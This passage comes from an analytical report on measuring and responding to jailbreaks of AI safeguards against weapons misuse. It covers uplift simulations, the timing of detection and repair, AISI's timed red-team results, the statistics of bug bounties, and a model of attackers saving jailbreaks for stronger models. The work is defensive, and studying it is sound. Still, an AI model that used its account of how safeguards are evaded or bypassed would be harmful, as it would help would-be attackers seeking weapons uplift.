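With the weaker safeguards, uplift reaches the threshold after four weeks. A calendar month is slightly longer, and uplift would be about $152 million by its end, so this developer could not justify a one-month grace period. With the stronger safeguards, it would have nearly eight weeks. The jailbreak makes both sets equally useless, but attempts already under way had made less progress against the stronger set, so they take longer to finish. Safeguards that eventually fail can therefore still be worth having because they give the developer time to respond.

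One of the simulation's three assumptions is that the assistant behaves like the pre-mitigation model once the safeguards fail. This is cautious, because jailbreaks often make a model's answers less complete. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers its protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes this loss of detail in most of the jailbreaks that testers found.

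The simulation also assumes that a novice's rate of progress depends only on their current chance of success and the assistant they can use. This lets it move someone from one curve to the other in the middle of an attempt, but it may understate the risk. A novice held up by refusals may already have bought equipment and practised the laboratory work. Once the assistant starts answering, that person could advance much faster than someone who reached the same chance of success with an unguarded model but without that preparation.

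Clymer and colleagues also assume that the jailbreak does not change how many attempts people make. If news of the jailbreak raised the number in the worked example from 10 to 15 a year, uplift would be the same for the first four weeks, because none of the new attempts would have finished, but it would later settle at $350 million instead of $225 million.

### An error in the printed pseudo-code

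The pseudo-code for one simulation run in the paper's appendix double-counts progress made before the jailbreak. The code first stores the novice's chance of success when the jailbreak appeared. It then finds the matching point on the pre-mitigation curve, moves forward by the time since the jailbreak, and reads off the new chance of success. That value already includes the earlier progress, but the code adds the stored value to it.

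The novice with a 1 percent chance would therefore jump to 2 percent on the day of the jailbreak, without doing any more work. In the worked example with the weaker safeguards, uplift would immediately rise from $100 million to $225 million, and no grace period would be short enough. Returning only the value from the pre-mitigation curve corrects this.

The code seems to contain two more errors, both from confusing the day of the simulation with the age of an attempt. For attempts that begin after the jailbreak, it measures progress from the day of the jailbreak, so someone who starts ten weeks later gets credit for ten weeks of work on the first day. This also overstates risk. The second error understates risk. When the code looks up how likely an attempt is to last a given time, it uses the number of days since the simulation began, so a 10-day attempt that starts on day 300 gets the small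 weight of a 310-day attempt. With that weighting, risk would fade over a long simulation instead of levelling off as it does in the published curve, so that curve presumably came from different code. Anyone who wants to reuse the simulation should rewrite these steps.

### The timing condition

The simulation shows how long a developer has between a complete failure of its safeguards and the moment when risk crosses the threshold. The developer is fast enough if

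detection delay + repair delay < time to threshold

Physical security has a similar rule, which the security writer Winn Schwartau writes as P > D + R, meaning that protection must last longer than detection and reaction combined. In Schwartau's example, a jewellery store's window offers no protection, the alarm goes off within a second and the police need two minutes to respond, so the robbers have 121 seconds. A developer whose safeguards have just failed is like that store, protected only by the time the attacker still needs to complete their project.

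The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy stated the same condition in words, requiring the company to find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough that they do not meaningfully increase an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. In its safeguards report, Anthropic estimates that it can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but that fixing a fundamental weakness exposed by an attack could take weeks or months. With four weeks to the threshold, a ten-day fix leaves 18 days to notice the jailbreak. A two-month fix would come too late even if the developer noticed the jailbreak on the first day, so the developer could meet the deadline only by restricting access.

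The same report gives Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, 30 days to investigate and act after the company learns of a change that could seriously weaken its case. This is close to the grace period in the 2025 proposal. Both periods start when the developer finds out, so any delay in detection adds to the total time before a response. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers rehearse their response before release, which could at least stop them from spending the grace period working out who is allowed to restrict access.

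The detection delay depends largely on how often the red team tests. Suppose the developer in the worked example tests every four weeks. If a jailbreak appears just after a test, the next test finds it only as risk reaches the threshold, with no time left for repair. On average, the developer would have two weeks for repair. In the published example, with three months to the threshold and one month for repair, monthly testing allows two tests before the repair has to begin, but both could miss the jailbreak. If each test has a one-half chance of finding it, both will miss it in one case out of four, or more often if the same people try the same ideas twice.

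Continuous testing removes the wait between tests, but the red team still needs time to search. If it takes six weeks to find a method that an outsider found yesterday, it will be about six weeks behind. Following forums and markets, as the second policy allows, can shorten the search, and so can reports from outsiders. AI Frontiers calls for reporting channels that stay open all year instead of for a month or two.

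A single deadline for every jailbreak is also rather crude. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity has four scores, two of which reflect how quickly a jailbreak could become a real problem. One measures how much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and the other measures how easily an attacker can obtain it. A public jailbreak gets the full score for ease of access, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. A developer could use scores like these to decide which jailbreaks need a response within days.

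### Jailbreaks that outsiders keep private

The simulation assumes that everyone gets the jailbreak on the same day. If its finder keeps it private, fewer attempts benefit and risk rises more slowly, but the developer may not learn of it for a long time. In the worked example with the weaker safeguards, a jailbreak used in one attempt in ten raises uplift from $100 million to $112.5 million, which stays below the threshold. If half of all attempts use it, perhaps because someone sells it, uplift crosses the threshold after 20 weeks. That is ample time for a repair if the developer notices the jailbreak within those weeks, but otherwise its running estimate will still be $100 million.

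Anthropic considers private jailbreaks an unlikely route to a weapon. An attacker working alone would have to find one well before bounty hunters, independent testers and people who post jailbreaks publicly. A seller would have to find buyers who would not report it for the reward. This argument is reasonable where honest finders can report jailbreaks to the developer. But according to AI Frontiers, many developers have no official way to report them, and some researchers avoid existing bounty programmes because of their secrecy agreements. Several well-meaning people could then know about a jailbreak without the developer finding out.

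Some attackers may also have a reason to wait. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, models an attacker who can use a jailbreak now or save it for a more capable model. The chance that it still works halves every h months. Its value if it works rises by one unit every τ months, the time in which AI capabilities double. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

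U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

This is highest at Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or at zero if that is negative. The essay uses τ = 4.3 months, a figure from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. The best delay is then about 13 months for an attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of a year, a little over four months if the half-life is six months, and zero if it is below three months.

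If attackers reason like this, the developer can infer little from a quiet period, and a new model might face several unknown jailbreaks soon after release. The remedy is to shorten the half-life by finding the same weaknesses independently. For a later stage of AI capability, Anthropic plans in its 2026 policy to make its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. But the essay assumes patient, calculating attackers, which fits well-funded groups much better than the novice with $30,000 in Clymer and colleagues' estimate.

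### Testing whether patches hold

A repair counts only if the patch works, and one jailbreak gives a developer very little evidence of that, because the red teamer who found it either gets past the patch or does not. Clymer and colleagues propose a test in which different red teamers continue from different variants of the jailbreak. This provides more evidence because each variant is a separate "what if" case. If a patch stops eight red teamers out of ten and the other two carry on as before, the developer should calculate the risk for the two groups separately, as it does for any red teamers whose curves differ.

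Variants of one jailbreak are similar, so this test mostly shows whether a patch covers attacks close to the original. Anthropic ran a broader test using about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise, which it divided by date. It had language models write variations on the jailbreaks in the earlier half, trained a classifier on those variations and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. On some sets of harmless questions, including advanced biology, the false alarm rate rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

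This is good evidence that a patch can stop attacks it was not trained on. It is weaker evidence about evasion effort, because the people who wrote the later prompts had never faced the new classifier and could not adapt to it. Red teamers can adapt if they are given live variants, as Clymer and colleagues propose. Anthropic expects some future attacks to get around this kind of patch entirely.

Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create the new classifier and one or two hours to evaluate it, but putting a classifier into use can take days. A developer that needs three days to respond should test with a three-day delay rather than the 24 hours in the 2025 proposal. Testing with the shorter delay would overstate how often novices have to start again.

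When it wrote the report, Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on one day in five to ten, or fewer. If novices in the worked example kept a steady pace and had an unguarded model one day in five, uplift would be $125 million, still below the threshold. A novice who saved up questions for those days would do much better, but the uplift model does not account for this.

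### Fast harms and many routes

The timing condition is useful only when the harm would take longer than the response. If a universal jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, a one-month response is far too slow, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. Even a daily patch might be too slow. For such threats the developer has to rely on safeguards that hold from the start, and continuous testing can provide a warning only if the red team finds the jailbreak before attackers do.

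Anthropic raises the possibility that someone could get a detailed plan from a model in a brief period and then carry it out over weeks or months without further help. It thinks novices are far more likely to need sustained advice, but says it has no confident view of how likely this threat is. If the threat is real, a patch on the second day would not stop anyone who saved the plan on the first. The developer would then have to judge its deadline by how long it takes to get the plan rather than how long the whole project takes.

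Some kinds of misuse, such as creating malicious software, involve too many routes to harm for any set of test requests to cover. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that should be especially easy to get past the safeguards, for instance because it closely resembles legitimate work. If red teamers cannot get help with that task, they probably cannot get help with the others. The developer still needs evidence that the task is among the easiest, because otherwise the red teamers' failure might only mean that the task was a bad choice.

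### False alarms and the use of an uncertain model

Cautious estimates compound when they are multiplied together. Suppose the true uplift is $100 million a year. If a developer, to be safe, doubles its estimates of the number of attempts, the damage per success, and the help the model gives to novices, it will arrive at $800 million. With a threshold of $150 million, it would have to restrict a model that was actually within the limit. If this kept happening, staff would probably learn to ignore the estimate, even when it was right. Clymer and colleagues offer no remedy and leave reliable, less conservative evaluations to future research.

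Anthropic drew a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. Its 2025 report says confident numerical statements about this risk are infeasible, so the company set itself a mostly qualitative standard of identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way. This standard avoids false precision, but it gives the company no way to calculate how many days it has to respond after a jailbreak appears.

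Clymer and colleagues think that an uncertain model is generally better than none, as long as developers are cautious about results that depend heavily on its details. The case for using one is stronger for deadlines than for the yearly total. The number of attempts and the damage per success are among the hardest inputs to estimate, but they only scale the whole risk curve up or down. How quickly risk moves from its guarded level to its unguarded one depends on how long attempts last and how much the safeguards had slowed them. In the worked example with the weaker safeguards, half of the increase has happened after six and a half weeks, whether there are 10 attempts a year or 1,000. A developer that distrusts its estimate in dollars could still use a figure like this to set its grace period.

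## Timed tests by expert attackers

In the early 1990s, computer security researchers proposed measuring how much effort it takes to breach a system. They soon ran into most of the problems that AI developers now have when they time red-team attacks on their models.

### Effort to breach

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) looked for a security counterpart to time to failure, which reliability engineers use to describe a machine. They objected to the security ratings of the time, which graded how carefully a system's makers had designed it, because an owner cannot tell from such a grade how well the system will resist an attack.

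Time itself would not do, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues replaced it with the effort an attacker expends, a broad quantity that includes money, hours, experience and ability. It also includes preparation away from the target, and attacks that take almost no time, such as offering a bribe. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security of a system is the function

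R(e) = P(E > e)

which is the probability that the system survives an attack of effort e. The hazard rate, h(e) = f(e)/R(e), where f is the probability density of E, gives the chance of a breach per further unit of effort for an attacker who has not yet succeeded.

Littlewood and colleagues separate the effort needed to breach a system from the effort attackers expend in a year, which depends more on the attackers than on the system. Clymer and colleagues make the same distinction, with the red team measuring the first and experts estimating the second.

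Extrapolating from a short test requires knowing how the hazard rate changes. Attackers presumably try their best ideas first, so the rate should fall as those ideas run out. But attackers also learn about the system as they go, which should raise the rate. If the two effects cancel out, the rate is constant and E has an exponential distribution, a common assumption about software failures. Littlewood and colleagues did not know which effect was stronger. They also allowed for the possibility that R(e) levels off above zero, so that some systems would survive unlimited effort, but AISI has not yet found an AI model like that.

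If the rate λ is constant and attackers are independent, the probability of surviving attacks of effort e₁ to eₙ is exp(−λ(e₁ + … + eₙ)). A thousand one-hour attacks would then be as dangerous as one thousand-hour attack. Littlewood and colleagues called this approach very naive, because attackers may share ideas or all start from the same short list. They suggested settling such questions with experiments in which "tame" attackers would try to break into a designated system.

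### Students against a university network

*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) reported a pilot experiment of this kind at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Final-year engineering students with a strong interest in computers attacked an ordinary network of 22 workstations and a file server while other people continued to use it. The experimenters promised each student a fixed payment for following the rules, and a prize for the most successful. The students had to complete a report on each attack in stages, before, during and after it, and file another report on each breach.

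Of the 22 students who came to the briefing, 13 took part, and in seven weeks they sent in 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports. The experimenters set no end date at first, because a deadline might have changed how the students spread their effort. Almost half of the reports arrived in the first few days, and after about five weeks so little was happening that the experimenters announced a deadline.

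The reported times were unreliable. Some students counted only their hours at the keyboard and left out planning. Others worked on several attacks at once and could not tell how much time each one took. Students also disagreed about what counted as a breach. All nine who tried the most common attack succeeded, but one had to look up the procedure in manuals and took much longer than most of the others. Olovsson and colleagues had picked people with similar backgrounds to avoid this kind of variation. They found no way to combine working hours, computer time, borrowed software and experience into a single number.

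Most of the students at the closing meeting thought the points and the prize had not affected what they did and that their own interest had mattered more. Some participants had stopped once they controlled the file server, disappointed that it had been so easy. Only six students came to the meeting, and they had been the most productive, so the experimenters never found out why the others had lost interest.

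In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data from such experiments to divide an attack into three phases. In the learning phase, attackers learn about the system and rarely breach it. *Security intrusion process* (1997), a companion article, attributes any breach in this phase to luck. In the standard phase, attackers use known methods and often succeed. In the innovative phase, they have run out of known methods and must invent new ones, and they again rarely succeed. The times between breaches in the standard phase followed an exponential distribution, as they would if the hazard rate were constant.

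This suggested that the mathematics of reliability might work for security too. However, the result applied to students using known methods on a network with modest protection. Breaches were rare in the innovative phase, which matters most for a well-defended system, so there was little data on it. Twelve years later, *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveyed work from 1981 to 2008 and found the validity of most methods for measuring security "strikingly unclear". AI developers therefore started with a sensible definition of evasion effort but little knowledge of how it behaves.

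### AISI's times

The best-known timed results for AI safeguards come from two tests of biological misuse by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Testers took ten minutes to get past the safeguards of one system and more than seven hours to get past those of another released six months later. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, an expert found and applied an attack that was already public in the first test, but the testers had to develop a new universal jailbreak in the second. The UK government's press release about the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the difference as a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

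In Jonsson and Olovsson's terms, the ten minutes belong to the standard phase and the seven hours to the innovative phase. The factor of 40 is therefore the difference between applying a published attack and developing a new one. The gap is probably wider for novices, because many of them could apply a published attack fairly quickly, but UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a new one. The gap closes once somebody publishes the new jailbreak.

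Other AISI results vary widely by system and topic. Davies reported that a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours on one model, while getting the same model to comply with other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about 5 hours. AISI's times for models with published weights are about as short as those for the least protected hosted models.

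Davies attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies have put into their safeguards. In data from a public competition that AISI ran with the red-teaming company Gray Swan, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance to attack. Davies had once heard people predict that smarter models would understand when someone was trying to trick them, but an AI company cannot assume that a more capable model will take longer to jailbreak.

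UK AISI also found gaps within a single topic, where some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. The evasion time for those requests is zero, and a developer that reports only the time to a universal jailbreak will overlook them.

The series continued in 2026 with a test of safeguards against hacking. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* identified the model as GPT-5.5 and reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks the model carries out as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version of the system.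 AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

Six hours can't be soundly compared with the 10 minutes that non-biological requests took on an earlier model, or with the seven hours for biological misuse in 2025, because the tests differ in topic, in model and possibly in how the team kept time. The first comparison would suggest great progress and the second would suggest none.

Reports on later models give less detail about how many hours attacks took. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, writes that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. In September 2026, OpenAI judged its next model, GPT-6 Astra, to be significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based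 on offline tests and jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders. That judgment gives the direction of the change, but no number that a developer could put into the uplift model.

### How much one time can show

Davies called time a rough metric, and a single test can leave the average time to a jailbreak very uncertain. If these times are exponentially distributed, as Jonsson and Olovsson found for standard attacks, a single break after 7 hours is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true average anywhere from about 2 hours to about 280 hours. This range is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that the distribution holds for AI safeguards.

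Comparisons between systems are not much more reliable. For two equally strong systems, the chance that one takes at least k times as long to break as the other is 2/(1 + k). The table applies this formula to AISI's comparisons, treating each time as the result of one test.

| Comparison | Ratio of times | Chance of a gap at least this large between equally strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart | 42 | 5% |
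| Biological and other requests to the same model | 30 | 6% |
| Two companies' recent models | 10 | 18% |

On these numbers the improvement over six months is probably real, but its size is almost unknown. The 95 percent range for the true ratio runs from 1.1 to about 1,600, so "40-fold" is far too precise.

The comparison between companies is even weaker, because Davies was illustrating the range of results and presumably chose models from near its two ends. If a team tests five equally strong systems once each, the slowest to break will take at least ten times as long as the fastest 63 percent of the time. What the testers had to do is better evidence of a real difference than how many hours they took. UK AISI found that some systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anybody could look up, while others took specialists many hours.

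Ten independent breaks of the same system would greatly narrow the 95 percent range for the average, to roughly 0.6 to 2.1 times the estimate. A second break by the same team would not be independent, because the team already knows how to break the system. The developer therefore needs ten testers or teams who do not share what they find. Separate evasion effort curves for individual red teamers would supply these repetitions, as long as the red teamers work independently.

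The developer also needs to decide in advance when testers may stop. As safeguards improve, more tests will end without a jailbreak. Such a result is right-censored, meaning it shows only that a jailbreak takes more effort than the tester spent. Suppose that three testers succeed after 5, 10 and 15 hours and two others give up after 40. If the times to a jailbreak follow an exponential distribution, the right estimate of the mean is the total effort divided by the number of successes, 110/3, or about 37 hours. Averaging only the successes would give 10 hours and make the safeguards look almost four times weaker.

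Even the second estimate can be wrong if testers choose when to give up. A tester who stops because every idea has failed gives the developer different information from one who stops because the work week is over. The experimenters could mostly only guess why the students at Chalmers stopped.

The figures also depend on how hours are counted. Six hours can mean elapsed time or the team's combined working time, so a six-hour test by four people could be recorded as 6 hours or 24. Testers also bring software they wrote beforehand, and few would count the months spent writing it. In the *GPT-5.6* system card, OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automatic searches for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on a single processor. If Penligent's account is right, AISI's testers still found some within hours. Processor hours clearly can't be converted to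 expert hours at a fixed rate, a problem Olovsson and colleagues could not solve in 1993.

### Testers who learn, tire or become predictable

A running estimate of risk requires repeated tests, and the testers' skill can change between them. AISI's attacks have improved along with the safeguards. If its team became twice as fast in the six months between its two tests, the second system would have taken the earlier team 14 hours, and the true improvement would be 84-fold. As a team learns, its tests make later systems look weaker than they are. For a risk estimate, this errs on the side of caution, and it is partly accurate because real attackers learn too. But a developer using the tests to judge whether its new classifier was worth the money will underestimate the improvement.

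Fatigue has the opposite effect and is more dangerous. If the red team loses interest, it finds fewer jailbreaks, and the estimated risk falls although the safeguards are no stronger. This can happen quickly with volunteers, whose activity in the Chalmers experiment had almost stopped after five weeks. Counting hours of work instead of calendar weeks removes part of the problem, but a bored tester still achieves less per hour than a keen one.

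Safeguards can also adapt to a particular red team. AISI reports its jailbreaks to the companies, which then fix them, so its earlier findings help harden the next model it tests. OpenAI checks new models against the jailbreaks that testers found in earlier periods. These practices are sensible, but they may slow AISI more than they slow an outsider with different methods. To prevent this, Clymer and colleagues forbid the developer to train its safeguards on the red team's attempts, except through the ordinary patching that any user's jailbreaks would trigger. The exception is reasonable but large, because patching a red team's successful jailbreaks also adapts the safeguards to that team's style.

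To separate these effects, the developer could keep a frozen copy of an older model with its original safeguards and have testers attack the old and new systems in random order. The testers would have to be new to both systems. If they break the old one in the same time as earlier testers did, the team is no faster or slower than before, and any difference on the new system is due to the safeguards. This would cost more than a single test, but it would make the times from successive tests comparable.

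### Are the testers faster than a novice?

Even a precise measurement shows only how long the red team took, and the safety case relies on the claim that red teamers outperform novices on average. Clymer and colleagues propose remedies for the ways this claim could fail, and some are much better than others.

Contractors whom the developer hires for their record at evading safeguards should be much better at jailbreaking than most novices. But the proposal defines novices by their lack of experience in the field of harm, such as biology, so a skilled hobbyist jailbreaker who knows nothing about viruses would count as one. Such hobbyists are presumably a small share of would-be attackers, so the contractors should still be more skilled than the average novice. However, the hobbyists would get useful answers sooner than other novices and contribute a disproportionate share of the risk.

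To keep contractors from getting bored, the developer also removes those who perform much worse than the others. If times are exponentially distributed, one of two equally good testers will take at least three times as long as the other in half of all tests, so a developer that judges people on one or two results will mostly remove testers who were unlucky. It may also lose people with unusual methods, although Clymer and colleagues want a diverse team so that it covers more ways of attacking. Competing to stay on the team also gives testers a reason to keep discoveries to themselves. Most of the Chalmers students whom the experimenters consulted would have preferred to work in small groups, partly because they thought this was closer to how real attackers work.

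How the contractors' bonus is designed matters more than its size. At Chalmers, some students stopped once they had reached the most impressive goal, and a prize for the first universal jailbreak would encourage red teamers to do the same. They would then stop just where the evasion effort curve starts to show what patches and bans achieve. A bonus that grows with the demonstrated risk keeps them working through that part of the curve.

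It is less clear how much money motivates good testers. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. For such people, as for the most active students in 1993, interest in the work probably matters more than a bonus. Money matters most for the dull parts of the job, such as sending the two hundredth request.

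**Conflicts of interest.** The rule against owning shares in the developer is easy to state and check. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI and is now its chair, sold his early investment in Anthropic after he joined. But the rule doesn't cover the milder conflict of a contractor who owns no shares but wants to be hired again. That contractor may suspect that the developer would prefer to hear that an attack took forty hours rather than four. A government body doesn't depend on the developer's fees, but AISI has no regulatory power, so it still depends on companies agreeing to give it access.

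If the developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards at launch, the red team must get it beforehand. Red teamers may also use anything a novice could use, including other AI models, research papers, social media, black markets, hired crowd workers and a cash budget.

This is the best-supported part of the claim, at least for AISI. For AISI's tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI provided prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public, versions of its models without some guardrails, its internal policy guidance, and the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. It also switched off some protections so that AISI could probe the others separately. Novices don't have this kind of access, so AISI's times should be shorter than an outsider's, perhaps much shorter. But access differs between tests, so a company that opens its systems to testers may get a shorter time than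 a rival that shares nothing, even if its safeguards are better. A published number of hours therefore means little unless the testers' access is reported with it.

The novice's cash budget matters because $30,000 would buy about 320 hours of expert work at about $94 an hour, the top of AISI's ordinary pay scale. A novice would have trouble finding an expert willing to help with a weapon, but might hide the purpose or buy a finished jailbreak instead. A red team of experts already covers this possibility, but a team of ordinary contractors would cover it only if they were allowed to spend the same money.

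The experts' adjustment of the ban test to account for illegal methods is the weakest of the remedies, because the red team cannot check it. Illegal methods also matter beyond bans. Littlewood and colleagues counted bribery and blackmail of staff as attacks on a system, and the time spent on jailbreaks is irrelevant to such attacks.

The law also slows attackers down in ways that testers do not experience, since a novice who triggers an alarm may be investigated by the police. In the main test proposed by Clymer and colleagues, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score, which gives them a reason to be careful. The Chalmers students faced no real consequences if the system's owner noticed them, and Olovsson and colleagues doubted that the risk of detection had influenced them much. Real attackers are probably more cautious and therefore slower,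 which makes the red team's time a safer estimate of how long an attack would take. It is unclear whether this delay outweighs the time that illegal methods would save.

Testers who already know the right answer will immediately recognize a plausible but wrong reply and try again, while a novice may act on it and lose weeks. With continuous testing, red teamers will eventually get requests they have fulfilled before, so they will already know the answers. They may also find answers online if the developer uses harmless substitutes for the real questions.

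Of the three grading methods that Clymer and colleagues considered, the most realistic one is weakened most when testers already know the answer, because its heavy penalty for wrong submissions is meant to imitate a novice's uncertainty and these testers have none. The method that Clymer and colleagues chose, which has no penalty, has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Only the most cautious method, which gives everybody the answer at the start, treats experienced testers and newcomers alike. The developer then has to catch testers who feed the answer to the model and get it to repeat the text.

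The middle method is a fair compromise for a single test before release. For a running estimate, the most cautious method has the advantage of keeping the test equally difficult as testers gain experience, which Clymer and colleagues do not mention. With the other two methods, testers would memorise the answers over the months and finish faster, so the developer would see risk rising when nothing had changed. The developer could also avoid this problem by writing new requests for each round, but would then have to show that they were as hard as the old ones.

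The order of requests can also distort the curve. If testers can start with the easiest requests, they will have only hard ones left at the end, so their curve will start lower and climb more steeply than that of a novice, who meets easy and hard questions mixed together. Clymer and colleagues list some alternatives. The developer could assign requests at random, or in the order a real project would need them, with testers starting at different points. It could also let testers choose but score them by the category in which they have fulfilled the fewest requests. This last option seems the most practical, since it stops testers from collecting only easy answers and doesn't require the developer to know exactly how a project would unfold.

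**Judging success.** The times UK AISI published for its two systems run until the model complies with a high share of harmful requests. It cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could understand it. Clymer and colleagues score each reply against what the unguarded model would have given, which accounts for accuracy but not for whether a novice could understand the reply. An expert can get useful advice from a terse or garbled reply that would leave a novice stuck, which is another reason the red team's time is shorter than a novice's.

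For a novice working alone, most of the errors overstate the risk, because AISI's testers have more skill and far more information, and they don't have to fear arrest. Illegal methods and the loss of motivation over long tests may be exceptions.

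## Bug bounties and public challenges as continuing tests

Timing a few specialists shows how long evasion takes people like them, while a bug bounty recruits some of the much larger and more varied group of people who look for weaknesses after release. Clymer and colleagues favour a standing bounty over periodic tests because the developer doesn't have to extrapolate the evasion cost curve from one test to the next, as long as someone is working on the bounty.

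Clymer and colleagues also want bounty participants alongside the hired contractors because a varied team tries more kinds of attack. The history of the Arena, a public contest site run by the red-teaming company Gray Swan, offers some support for this. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the top performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models. A developer hiring on credentials would probably not have found this person.

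A developer can learn from a bounty how many hours all participants spent in total, how many hours the successful finder spent, how many different jailbreaks came in, and how large a prize it took to get them. People easily confuse the total hours with the finder's hours, and the two can differ greatly.

### Anthropic's bounties

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first large test of this kind, which used a prototype set of classifiers to guard a Claude model against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it for a prize of up to $15,000. To win, a participant needed a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the prototype also refused too many harmless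 questions to be practical.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of the system online for a week and let anyone attack it, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of effort. Exactly 339 people passed the first question, so the count apparently leaves out everyone who failed it. Four participants passed all eight questions, all in the last two days, and shared $55,000. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

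These participants had two advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and patched the classifiers. Both advantages push the test toward underestimating the effort a real attacker would need.

Simon Willison, a programmer and AI blogger, was disappointed that the first bounty counted only universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also have shown a worrying gap. Statistics support his criticism, because a test that counts only the rarest kind of success yields very little data. Anthropic's later bounties recorded partial successes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that answers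 more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The paper compares four systems, with top prizes between $25,000 and $35,000.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk finds | Finds per 100,000 queries | Finds that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 4 |
| Single classifier that reads request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
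| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 |

The lower bar gives 21 finds to analyse instead of 5, which is still a small number. If the production version were no stronger than the previous generation, it would still have had one find or none about 15 percent of the time, because it faced fewer queries. There is stronger evidence of improvement for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 finds in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in their favour only about 4 or 5 percent of the time.

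The test conditions also changed for the last two systems. Cunningham and colleagues replaced half of the questions, gave participants the old questions with their grading rubrics, and paid more for universal jailbreaks. The old questions and higher payments should have made the newer systems easier to break, so the improvement may be larger than it appears in the table, unless the new questions were harder.

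The production version also shows how much a successful finder's hours can differ from the total hours spent per find. Its only finder took 30 hours, but all the participants together spent an estimated 1,736. Treating 30 hours as the typical effort would be a mistake because it counts only the successful attempt. In the uplift model, 30 hours is less than one working week, while 1,736 hours is about 43 weeks, longer than the longest attempt in the worked example. If finds occur at a constant rate of one per 1,736 hours, about 9 percent of novices with the finder's skill would succeed within a 4-week attempt and about 60 percent within a 40-week one. The developer should put that whole distribution into the uplift model, since neither figure alone describes it.

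### OpenAI's biology bounties and the Gray Swan Arena

OpenAI has run a series of bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology. The *Bio bug bounty* for ChatGPT agent and the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had the same terms. They offered $25,000 to the first participant to find one prompt that got answers to all ten questions on biological and chemical safety from a fresh chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize but cut the questions to five, and covered the model only in the desktop version of the coding tool Codex.

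In July, OpenAI (2026) made this an ongoing private programme and doubled the prize to $50,000. The bounty now stays open and moves to each new model, much as the 2025 proposal recommends. Participants have to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement.

It is much harder to learn how many people took part, how many hours they spent and what they found. The sections on jailbreak testing in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report results from contracted testers but none from the bounties. Without this information, outsiders can't distinguish a bounty that fifty experts attacked for months without success from one that nobody attempted.

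Gray Swan's contests are more open. The company relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest competition yet, which offered $300,000 in prizes. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. New scenarios were to appear every week until 2 November. The contest was about indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider tries to take control of an AI agent by planting instructions in material it will come across, such as a web page. The user is the victim rather than the attacker, so a developer can't use these results directly to estimate misuse by its own users.

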